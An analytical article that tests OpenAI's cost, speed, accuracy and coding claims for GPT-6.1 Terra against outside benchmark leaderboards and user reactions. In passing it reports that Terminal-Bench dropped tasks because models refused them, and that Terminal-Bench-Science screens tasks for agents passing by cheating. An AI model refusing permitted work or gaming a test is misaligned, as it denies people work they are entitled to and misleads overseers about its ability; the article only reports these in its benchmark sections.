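On the leaderboard of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, GPT-6.1 Terra completes 41.8% of tasks, close to GPT-6 Astra's 42.6% and Claude Opus 5.5's 43.4%. OpenAI puts Terra's cost per task at about a ninth of Opus 5.5's, which is plausible. OpenAI's claim that Terra is much faster than Astra is harder to accept, because Terra took about one and a half times as long as Astra on the leaderboard.

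### Where the tasks come from

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, published the benchmark in June 2026, with help from more than 250 industry experts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, law, medicine, engineering and visual media. The team based the fields on the US government's classification of occupations and left out sectors whose core work isn't digital.

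The experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. With each, they supplied a description of the job, the input files, the software to use, the expected result and a way to check it. Reviewers accepted the proposal or sent it back for changes. Engineers then turned each accepted proposal into a test on a virtual computer and tried it out, and a committee of experts checked the reference answer and the scoring. When the paper came out, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for the committee's final check.

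OpenAI gives two examples of the tasks. In one, the model turns architectural drawings into a 3D model. In the other, it reviews an animated film shot by shot and writes a time-coded log for a restoration team. Both are far more demanding than entering an invoice. A good score is therefore evidence that Terra can handle complicated work, but it doesn't provide much evidence about whether Terra could process 100,000 simple documents with few mistakes.

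The team published only 150 of the tasks, about 10%, to make it harder for developers to train models on the rest. It plans to replace the public tasks about every six months. But the leaderboard results discussed here all come from public tasks. Terra's training data ends on 1 June 2026, around the time the benchmark appeared, so it probably contains few of the tasks. OpenAI could still have trained the model on similar work.

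### How the grading works

Like OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark has two overall results. The "score" includes partial credit, and the "pass rate" counts only tasks completed in full.

In many tasks, the model must meet a minimum requirement to earn any credit. In one manufacturing task, the model plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the model gets zero, however accurate the part would have been. Otherwise, the grading program measures how closely the part matches the expert's version. The same kind of measurement suits a 3D model made from architectural drawings, and a program could compare a film log with the reference log entry by entry.

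According to Sun and colleagues, ordinary code grades 93.2% of the published task types. An AI judge helps grade the other 6.8%, mostly where the result is an image or a video. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code combines the answers into a score.

The model has up to five hours per task. In the paper's tests, 3.8% of runs reached that limit, and the program graded whatever the model had produced by then.

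Terra's result is better evidence of its professional knowledge and planning than of its skill with graphical software, although OpenAI presents the results as a measure of computer use. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, and models often avoid it by writing scripts. The paper also classifies the failures of Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The model chose a wrong strategy in 30% of them, lacked specialist knowledge in 25%, and had trouble with on-screen controls in only 4%.

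### Terra's scores

Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard. The current version has 122 tasks. These are some of the results from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*:

| Model | Effort | Harness | Pass rate | Score | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4% | 10.2 million |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Max | Kimi Code | 43.4% | 74.4% | 8.5 million |
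| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | Claude Code | 43.4% | 71.6% | 21.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | Codex | 42.6% | 73.1% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Not listed | Codex | 41.8% | 69.8% | 5.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | Codex | 30.3% | 48.4% | 3.1 million |

Terra was fifth on this list until GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Qwen 4 took the top three places, with pass rates of 46.7% to 47.5%. It is now eighth at best, which is still strong for a model from OpenAI's third tier. Terra completed 51 of the 122 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September, completed 37.

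OpenAI reports that, at medium effort, Terra scores 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor for roughly a third of the cost, and performs on par with GPT-6 Astra.

The old Terra's result is on the archived first version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. That version has a different set of tasks and no entry for GPT-6.1 Terra.

| Model | Pass rate | Score | Estimated cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
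| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max effort | 38.2% | 63.2% | $1,340 | 4.2 billion | 25.9 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | $1,100 | 581 million | 6.3 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% | $318 | 930 million | 5.8 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 50.7% | $545 | 1.2 billion | 5.8 million |

When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a score of 59.3%, which includes partial credit. Astra fully completed only about a third of the tasks. The 15-point gain is probably also measured with partial credit.

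These figures don't quite fit OpenAI's two claims. Adding 15 points to GPT-5.6 Terra's 50.7% gives 65.7%, well above Astra's 59.3% rather than on par with it. OpenAI may have compared both Terras at medium effort, where the old one may have scored about 44%. It may also have used the newer set of tasks or tested Astra at a lower effort setting. In any of these cases, the gain over the old Terra's best result could be smaller than 15 points.

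The scores from the two versions can't make up for the missing data, because changing the tasks affected models differently. Astra's score rose from 59.3% to 73.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 53.6% to 48.4%.

### How close "on par" is

Terra completed one task fewer than Astra and two fewer than Opus 5.5. On a test of 122 tasks, these differences are too small to show which model is better. If Terra and Astra had different outcomes on 20 tasks, one of them would have to succeed on about 15 of those before luck became an unlikely explanation, a gap of ten tasks or about eight percentage points.

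Astra's lead in the partial-credit score is larger, at 3.3 points. Sun and colleagues ran some models three times and mostly found standard deviations of 1 to 3 points within each group of tasks. Averages over all 122 tasks should vary somewhat less, so Astra may really be a little better at the parts of a job that Terra leaves unfinished. "On par" is a fair description of the two models' pass rates.

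OpenAI says Terra matches Astra at medium effort, but this is less clear because Snorkel AI doesn't list an effort setting for either model. If Snorkel AI ran Terra at a higher setting, its leaderboard confirms that Terra can match Astra but not that it can do so at medium effort.

OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Claude in Claude Code and Kimi in Kimi Code, so comparing Terra with other companies' models also means comparing harnesses. In the paper's tests, switching only the harness moved GPT-5.5's pass rate by up to 4.9 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by up to 7.2. Switching the model in a fixed harness moved the pass rate by up to 16.8 points. The harness can also make little difference, as with MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which passed 29.5% of the tasks on the current leaderboard in both Codex and Claude Code. But Terra is only 1.6 points behind Opus 5.5, so a different harness could easily reverse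 their order.

The leaderboard may not be fully independent of OpenAI either. The scores OpenAI published in September for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 match Snorkel AI's to the decimal, which suggests they come from the same runs. OpenAI said it ran the GPT models itself. It may have taken the Claude scores from the leaderboard, and the leaderboard may have taken the GPT scores from OpenAI. Snorkel AI calls the entries "submissions", so developers may have run their own models. The scoring rules are public, so this doesn't make the results wrong, but agreement between OpenAI and the leaderboard is weaker confirmation than it appears.

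### Cost compared with the old Terra and Astra

The lower prices explain most of the saving over GPT-5.6 Terra. Snorkel AI estimates that the old model's run cost $545. At the prices in force from August, that total is consistent with about 130 million tokens of fresh input, 1.07 billion of cached input and 5.8 million of output. The same tokens would cost about $213 on GPT-6.1 Terra, or 39% as much. The new model would have to use only slightly fewer tokens to match OpenAI's figure of one-third.

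The 15-point gain is more impressive because OpenAI didn't get it by letting the model work for much longer. GPT-6 Sol had already shown a similar improvement, scoring almost six points more than GPT-5.6 Terra in a run that cost $318.

Terra's price per token is one-tenth of Astra's, but its cost per task is probably more than one-tenth. The two models produced similar amounts of output on the current leaderboard, 5.5 million and 5.1 million tokens, but their input may differ more. On the first version, GPT-5.6 Terra processed about twice as much input as Astra, perhaps because it took more steps. If the new Terra does the same, it would cost $213, about a fifth of Astra's $1,100, for a nearly equal pass rate.

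### The ninefold saving over Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI also compares Terra with Claude Opus 5.5, with Terra at max effort. It puts Terra's token efficiency at "over three times" that of Opus 5.5 and its price per token at a quarter, and concludes that Terra is about nine times cheaper per task. But being exactly three times as efficient at a quarter of the price would already make it twelve times cheaper. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because "over three times" would make the saving larger.

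A likely explanation is that OpenAI's token efficiency counts only output, while the cost includes input as well. The leaderboard is consistent with this, since Opus 5.5 wrote 3.9 times as many output tokens as Terra. Input costs may differ by a smaller factor. Suppose a task costs $9 on Opus 5.5, roughly its average on the first version of the leaderboard, and half of that is for output:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Difference |
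| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | $4.50 | $0.375 | 12 times |
| Input | $4.50 | $0.625 | 7.2 times |
| Whole task | $9.00 | $1.00 | 9 times |

Only the $9 total is based on a measurement. The rest shows how a twelvefold saving on output and a smaller saving on input could produce OpenAI's figure.

Caching is a good reason to expect less than a fourfold saving on input. Opus 5.5 processed 4.2 billion input tokens in its $1,340 run, so its input cost at most $0.32 per million tokens on average, even if the whole bill was for input. OpenAI's comparison implies a list price of about $4 per million, so almost all of that input must have come from the cache. If GPT-6.1 Terra had the mix of fresh and cached input estimated for GPT-5.6 Terra, its input would cost about $0.15 per million, and Opus's would cost at most about twice as much.

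The same figures suggest that OpenAI's ninefold saving is about right, or perhaps a little high. The $213 estimate for Terra is about one-sixth of the cost of the Opus run, but it assumes that the new Terra uses as many tokens as the old one. If it uses fewer, its cost could fall to one-ninth.

A company would save a smaller percentage on the whole job, because both models fail more than half of these tasks and someone has to check the results. If checking takes 15 minutes and the employee costs $60 an hour, it adds $15 to every task. The total is then $24 with Opus 5.5 and $16 with Terra, a saving of one-third. The percentage saved would be larger where checking is quick or automatic.

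### Speed

OpenAI says Terra finishes tasks more than three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but Terra was slower than Astra on the current leaderboard.

| Model | Total runtime for 122 tasks | Average per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 hours 12 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 124 hours 36 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177 hours 11 minutes | 87 minutes |

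If Terra had been three times as fast as Astra, it would have needed about 27 hours. Snorkel AI has no result for GPT-6.1 Sol on that list, so the other half of the claim can't be checked there.

Different effort settings could explain some of the conflict. OpenAI may have measured speed at medium effort, while the leaderboard run may have used a higher setting. But Terra generated only 8% more output than Astra, so longer reasoning can't explain most of the extra time unless Terra also generates output more slowly. That would be surprising in a smaller model built for speed.

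Terra averaged about 12 output tokens per second over the whole run, and Astra about 18. Both rates are low enough to suggest that the models spent most of the time waiting for programs to finish, screens to load or the server to respond, rather than generating text. A long simulation takes a while with any model, and takes longer if the model runs it twice.

Runtimes also vary between test setups. Astra averaged about an hour per task on the first version of the leaderboard and 39 minutes on the current one, although the tasks had changed too. So OpenAI's speed claim may be accurate for its own tests, especially on tasks with many short steps, such as filling in forms. For long professional projects, the leaderboard gives no reason to expect Terra to finish sooner than Astra.

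## How accurate is it, and how well does it code and write?

GPT-6.1 Terra makes far fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's own test, and it solves more than twice as many tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. It still scores lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on that benchmark, although OpenAI says it beats Sol at scientific programming. Much less evidence supports the claim that it writes better.

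### Factual errors

OpenAI measures factual errors with an internal set of prompts designed to trick models, according to Wheatley. A prompt might ask about an obscure person or contain a false assumption that the model has to notice. At low effort, OpenAI reports an error rate of 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At max effort, GPT-6.1 Terra's rate is 4.3%, 18 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's.

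| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fall in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 69% |
| Max | About 22% | 4.3% | About 81% |

The new Terra makes fewer errors at low effort than the old one did at max. Most people will use the default setting, medium, where its error rate is probably between 4.3% and 16.7%.

Grading such a test means checking the claims in each answer against reliable sources. In earlier factuality tests, OpenAI used a second model with web access to do this, and it may have done the same here. The error rate also depends on whether it counts answers or individual claims. If each answer makes ten claims and counts as wrong when any of them is false, an error rate of 16.7% for answers would correspond to about 1.8% for claims, and the old Terra's 53.6% would correspond to about 7.4%.

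Users should see much lower error rates in everyday work, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. If 2% of users' questions were this hard and both models got 0.5% of the rest wrong, then at low effort the old Terra would be wrong on about 1.6% of all questions and the new one on about 0.8%. Errors would fall by roughly half instead of 69%, because the example assumes the new model is no better on the easy questions.

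More reasoning helps because a model's first plausible answer is often wrong in a way the model can detect. Working through the question first can reveal that two dates conflict, that the question assumes something false, or that the model lacks the answer. Reasoning can't supply a fact missing from the training data, so a web search is likely to help more with recent events.

Higher effort also costs more. If a low-effort answer takes 300 output tokens and a max-effort answer takes 10,000, the extra tokens cost about $0.05. On OpenAI's prompts, that would prevent about one error for every eight answers, at a cost of $0.39 per error prevented. On everyday questions with a twentieth as many errors to prevent, the cost would be nearly $8 per error, which is cheap for a legal letter but expensive for a product description.

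AA-Omniscience, a benchmark listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, measures both factual recall and hallucination (presenting something false as fact). Measuring both is useful because a model could lower its error rate by declining to answer, so that rate alone doesn't show how much the model knows.

OpenAI's system card addendum also measures hallucinations on conversations that users had flagged for errors. These reflect what people really ask, but they include only the errors that someone noticed and reported. They can also favor a new model over an older one. If the flagged answers came from the older model, it has already got every question wrong at least once, so a new model that was no more accurate overall could still do better because it tends to fail on different questions. The same would be true of the internal prompts if OpenAI collected them from its older models'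 mistakes.

Terra's 4.3% and the 4.2% that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September probably measure different things. Astra's figure comes from an "internal hallucination benchmark" that seems to test for false claims about what the model can do, rather than about the world. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% on that benchmark, about three times Astra's score, and OpenAI's announcement says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities.

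### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 software engineering tasks, in which a model writes and debugs code, configures systems and recovers from failures using only a command line. It revises July's version 3.0, which had 74 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench, the August update removed eight tasks: two because the latest models always solved them, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved technical problems. The update also fixed 19 other tasks and gave models up to eight hours per task, so that they rarely run out of time.

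OpenAI reports a score of 50.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra at max effort. The other figures below are from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, also at max effort. They are consistent with five attempts per task, or 330 in total, so the table also gives each score as a number of successful attempts.

| Model | Score | Successful attempts out of 330 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 214 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 192 |
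| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 192 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50.3% | 166 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 49.4% | 163 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 123 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.5% | 71 |

OpenAI scored Astra at 57.9% at launch, one successful attempt fewer than on the leaderboard, which suggests that OpenAI's tests and the leaderboard are close enough to compare. Terra's improvement of almost 29 points is far too large to be luck, though its three-attempt lead over GPT-6 Sol could easily be.

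Training on the test tasks also probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Terra's training data ends before version 3.0 came out, and the benchmark's website includes a marker string with a request that developers keep the data out of training.

The score probably understates how well Terra would handle routine programming, such as fixing a typo or adding a field to a form, because the team removes tasks once every leading model solves them reliably. For the hardest coding work, OpenAI recommends Sol or Astra. Sol looks like the better choice on this benchmark, since it matched Astra's score in a run that cost about $600, compared with $3,300 for Astra's.

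The choice between Terra and Sol depends on how hard the work is. At half the price per token, Terra costs about 58% as much as Sol per successful attempt if both models use the same number of tokens. Terra would cost more per successful attempt if it used more than about 1.7 times as many tokens as Sol.

A developer could also try Terra first and switch to Sol when the code fails its tests. At Terra's 50.3% success rate, this would cost 99.7% as much as using Sol from the start, because every task would need a Terra attempt at half the price of a Sol attempt, and about half would then need Sol as well. It would also take longer, though the extra attempt might solve some tasks that Sol alone would miss. On easier work, where Terra succeeds nine times out of ten, this approach would cost 40% less than using Sol throughout.

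This works only if the tests catch the failures. A benchmark has a grading program for every task, but a company may have few tests for its older software.

### Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 uses a similar setup for scientific research. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. In one task, the model must use satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, following an expert's written rules. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof.

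Terminal-Bench reports that researchers proposed 920 tasks, reviewers approved 464 for development, and 70 made it into the first release. Before accepting a task, the team also checks whether an agent can pass it by cheating. Each model attempts every task three times, and a program grades the results in a separate environment.

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra outperforms GPT-6.1 Sol at lower cost and comes within five percentage points of Claude Opus 5.5 at less than a fifth of the estimated cost. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* lists Opus 5.5 at 63.3%, at a cost of $4,874. If OpenAI used the same figures, Terra scored between about 58% and 63% and cost less than $975.

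| Model | Score | Cost of the full run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | $4,997 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | $4,874 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (estimate) | 58–63% | Under $975 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | $6,990 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | $4,220 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | $1,980 |

On this estimate, the new Terra solves about seven times as many tasks as the old one, which scored between 7% and 10% in all five fields. Part of that increase comes from the benchmark's design, because the team chose tasks that were difficult for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest models available to it at the time. This lowered the scores of models from that generation and left newer models with different weaknesses more room to improve. But the selection can hardly explain all of a sevenfold increase, especially since Terra's score also more than doubled on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

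The order of the leading models is less certain. Snorkel AI gives a margin of 3.3 points for Opus 5.5, which matches one standard error for 210 independent attempts. If Terra's margin is similar, the standard error of the difference between their scores is nearly five points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. Astra's score is also inconsistent, at 64.6% in OpenAI's launch announcement and 68.1% on the leaderboard.

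Chance may also explain why Terra beats GPT-6.1 Sol here but trails it by almost eight points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terra's skill with images may also help it here, since some of the science tasks involve satellite pictures or tissue scans. Software engineering from a command line requires less of that skill.

The saving over Opus 5.5 is easy to believe. Terra's tokens cost a quarter as much, so using about 20% fewer of them, or drawing more of its input from the cache, would be enough to bring its total cost below a fifth of Opus 5.5's.

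### Writing

OpenAI says Terra has "clearer, more natural writing" and is good at drafting proposals, but its launch post has no section on writing. The scores for facts, code and computer use don't measure whether a proposal is persuasive or a difficult email is tactful. Until someone tests this directly, the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own description.

OpenAI based part of its case for Astra on customers' impressions when it launched the model. Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes a coding agent, said Astra's test reports were clearer and more concise. His feedback is useful because Cognition reads many such reports, but it concerns Astra rather than Terra, and OpenAI chose which quotes to publish.

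Writing is harder to grade than code because good readers disagree. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench assesses communication style using 30 personality traits rated by judges and 21 measured characteristics. It can show that two models sound different, but it doesn't check whether what they write is correct. A company could get a more useful answer by giving its staff unlabeled drafts from both Terras and measuring how much the staff edit them before sending.

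For drafts that a person will read and edit, Terra's lower price hardly matters. A 300-word message is about 400 tokens, which cost $0.002 on GPT-6.1 Terra and $0.004 on GPT-6.1 Sol, not counting input or reasoning. An employee paid $30 an hour earns that $0.002 difference in about a quarter of a second. Even if reasoning made both drafts ten times as expensive, Sol would be worth the extra money if its draft saved three seconds of editing. Terra's price matters more for messages sent automatically in large numbers, but nobody checks those for factual errors.

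## What did outside testers and users find?

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6.1 Terra 48 points at max effort on its Intelligence Index, an overall measure of a model's ability. Terra scores six points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra and costs less than a third as much per task, but it scores four points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. It costs half as much per token as Sol but writes about twice as many tokens, so it saves less than the price suggests. Many early users were disappointed, mostly because they had hoped it could beat Claude Opus 5.5.

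### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Version 5, which came out the day after Terra, has nine benchmarks in four groups, each counting for a quarter of the score.

| Group | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% |
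| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software engineering from a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do research tasks from a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
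| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts and avoid making them up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions in many fields | 10% |

Most of the scores are percentages that go straight into the average. Terra's 42% on FrontierCode, for example, adds 6.3 points to its total. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, like those in chess, based partly on side-by-side comparisons of two models' documents. Artificial Analysis converts each rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points.

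AI models do much of the grading of those documents. Artificial Analysis says the judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias toward models from a judge's own family.

The index has two advantages over the results that AI companies publish. Artificial Analysis tests every model under the same conditions, and in several benchmarks it uses its own harness, Stirrup, so differences between Codex and Claude Code can't affect those results. It has also made contamination less likely, because 60% of the score now comes from benchmarks with private test sets or unpublished answers.

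But none of the nine benchmarks involves clicking through ordinary software, which is the work OpenAI mainly built Terra for. AutomationBench-AA comes closest. Its 657 tasks cover fields such as finance, sales and customer support, in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model that breaks any of a task's rules gets no credit for that task, even if it finished most of the work. But the model sends commands directly to the apps, so it never has to find a button on a screen. The index is therefore better evidence of Terra's general ability than of its computer use.

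### Terra's score and cost

Artificial Analysis first tested Terra on version 4.3.2. The table also includes results from slightly earlier revisions of version 4.3.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | $5.46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |

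TMTPost reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ten ahead of Terra. All the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at max effort.

The new Terra costs 71% less per task than the old one, close to the 75% maximum that lower token prices alone could save.

Terra's saving over Sol is smaller than the price per token suggests. The engineer Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol*, points out that Terra generated 130 million output tokens during the test and Sol only 67 million, and that Terra's cost per task was 44% lower, although its price per token is 50% lower. At list prices, Terra's output would cost $650 and Sol's $670, so most of Terra's saving probably came from cheaper input. On a job with little input and a lot of reasoning, Terra at max effort might save hardly anything.

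Artificial Analysis also looks at whether a model is "Pareto-optimal", which means that no other tested model scores at least as high for less money. GPT-5.6 Terra was not, because GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the same score at 18% of the cost.

GPT-6.1 Terra was Pareto-optimal at low and medium effort, but not at the higher settings. The most likely reason is competition from GPT-6.1 Sol, which was on the frontier at every effort level when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Sol's scores on version 4.3 ranged from about 42 at low effort to 52 at max. It would match Terra's 48 somewhere between those settings, with fewer tokens than it needs at max. If matching that score costs $0.40 or less, there is little reason to run Terra at max effort. A developer who finds Terra too weak at medium effort should probably try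 Sol at a lower setting before raising Terra's effort.

### What changed in version 5

Version 5 replaced or revised more than half of the benchmarks, so Terra's score of 48 can't be compared with scores on the new version. With no change to the models themselves, Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 and Sol's from 52 to 55, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

Older scores are even more misleading, because the tests have since become harder. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives the old Terra 57 points on version 4.1.1, and comparing that with the new Terra's 48 would wrongly suggest that the model had become much worse. Among other changes, Artificial Analysis has replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

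Terra is among the ten highest-scoring models in the version 5 announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026), behind Opus 5.5, Astra and Sol. It is the cheapest of the ten at $0.96 per task, while the most expensive, Claude Fable 5.1, costs $13.04.

| Cost per task at max effort | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3.26 | $6.24 | 91% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.72 | $1.27 | 76% |
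| GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.40 | $0.96 | 140% |

Terra's cost rose the most, which reduces its saving over Sol from 44% to 24%, or $0.31 per task. An employee paid $30 an hour earns that in 37 seconds, so on work of this difficulty Sol would be worth the extra money if it saved a minute of checking.

Terra looks better against Claude. Opus 5.5 at low effort costs $0.98 per task, about the same as Terra at max effort, but its score falls to 35, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at max effort. At about a dollar per task, Terra is almost certainly the better choice.

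Terra's best result is on FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding-agent company Cognition with 132 tasks from open-source projects. Each attempt is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, and a serious fault in any of several respects reduces its score to zero. Terra scored 42%, level with Astra and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 led with 46%, and Sol did no better than Terra.

OpenAI is unlikely to have trained Terra on these tasks, because they are private and Cognition launched this version of the test a day after Terra came out. The order of the models is less certain, because each made 396 attempts, which gives a standard error of at least 2.5 points. Opus's lead could therefore be due to chance. Terra trails Astra by almost eight points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it is too early to call them equally good at coding.

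### Reviews and first impressions

The favorable coverage on launch day relied heavily on OpenAI's own figures. In *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, an article for the technology site Android Authority, Schenck (2026) describes Terra as similar in performance to Sol at roughly half the price. Artificial Analysis's results support a weaker claim, that Terra is somewhat less capable than Sol and costs 24% to 44% less per task.

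Aleinikov prefers Sonnet 5.5 for quality, but it cost about 14 times as much per task as Terra because it generated 420 million output tokens. He also warns that Terra defaults to medium effort and Sonnet 5.5 to high, so a quick trial of both would favor Sonnet on quality and Terra on cost. His article draws on documentation and published test results, so it is more useful for planning a budget than for judging how Terra behaves in daily work.

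The analysts in LeMagIT's *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) found OpenAI's range of models confusing and thought the benchmarks poorly matched what businesses do. The French site still considers the price-performance ratio very attractive on paper.

Users were harsher in the reactions that TMTPost collected from X, Reddit and Hacker News within a day of the release. One person wrote that nobody cared whether the model was faster or cheaper, because OpenAI needed something stronger than Opus 5.5. A post on Reddit's Codex forum called the launch an advertisement for Claude. Another user saw no place for Terra in the range, because Luna costs a tenth as much and Sol is stronger. Others asked why OpenAI had published so few benchmark results. But some praised Terra for coming close to the flagship models at a much lower cost.

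These comments are good evidence of what people wanted from OpenAI, but they don't reliably show how well Terra works. Most of them are about the announcement, and people who post about new models on launch day tend to want the most capable one. A company with 100,000 invoices to process has different priorities and is less likely to post about them. TMTPost also selected the comments for an article about the launch's poor reception.

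One of the critics had tried the model and found it worse than GPT-6.1 Sol at operating a computer and slower than OpenAI had suggested. TMTPost doesn't report which tasks the user tried or at what effort setting, so the comparison with Sol is weak evidence. The complaint about speed is more credible because Terra also took longer than Astra on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard.

Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, called Terra the company's first model to make significant progress in writing, personality and understanding what users want. He also said it offered twice as much usage as Sol. By Artificial Analysis's figures at max effort, the same budget covers about 1.8 times as many tasks with Terra as with Sol on version 4.3.2, and 1.3 times as many on version 5, though ChatGPT's usage allowances may work differently.

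Ted Sanders, an OpenAI researcher, made more modest claims on Hacker News. He said Terra might be better than Sol and Astra at technical communication, was close to them in vision and computer use, and was faster, but was slightly worse at most other things. He also conceded that it wasn't a major release for subscribers. His account fits the outside results better than the launch post does, and an employee has little reason to understate what his company's product can do.

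### How OpenAI's claims compare with outside results

Outside testing supports OpenAI's claims about cost. OpenAI says Terra costs about a ninth as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which has different tasks and a different tester, Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task, about ten and a half times as much as Terra. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard also supports the claim that Terra is on par with Astra on that benchmark.

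Terra's results in scientific programming are less clear. OpenAI says Terra beats GPT-6.1 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science, but the top three in Artificial Analysis's run were Astra with 63%, Opus 5.5 with 59% and Sol with 58%, so Terra scored no higher than Sol. Terra could still be within five points of Opus 5.5, as OpenAI says, but its lead over Sol in OpenAI's test now looks more like luck.

The token counts are another reason to doubt that Terra is more than three times as fast as Sol at every setting. At max effort, Terra wrote 1.9 times as many tokens as Sol on the index. To finish in a third of the time, it would have to generate them almost six times as fast, unless most of the time was spent waiting for tools. The claim is easier to believe at medium effort, where Terra should write far fewer tokens.

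The claims about screens and images still rest on OpenAI's own OSWorld 2.1 and MMMU-Pro results. MMMU-Pro would be easier to check because Artificial Analysis already runs its 1,730 questions separately from the index.

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test of factual errors because it uses an internal set of prompts. AA-Omniscience also tests for factual errors, but its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions where the model gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 54% in September. If Sol answered half of the questions correctly, that rate would mean false answers to about 27% of the whole set. A similar hallucination rate for Terra wouldn't contradict the 4.3% error rate that OpenAI reports, but it would show that Terra still often guesses when it can't answer correctly.

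## What did rivals charge, and why did the price fall?

When GPT-6.1 Terra came out, the leading models from Google and Anthropic cost two to four times as much per token. A simple explanation for Terra's low price is that OpenAI had halved the price of its Sol tier in September, which left the old Terra costing more than a stronger model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon probably wasn't the reason, because Google announced it two days after Terra and charged twice as much. Competition and cheaper computation probably both contributed, but public evidence isn't enough to tell how much of the cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

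### What the competing models cost

Carbon was the strongest rival. It ranked first on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57 (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google built it for long engineering jobs and for finding and fixing security flaws, and reports a score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding real vulnerabilities. Carbon is less dominant at Terra's kind of work. In Google's own comparison, Opus 5.5 beats it on OSWorld, with 87.2%.

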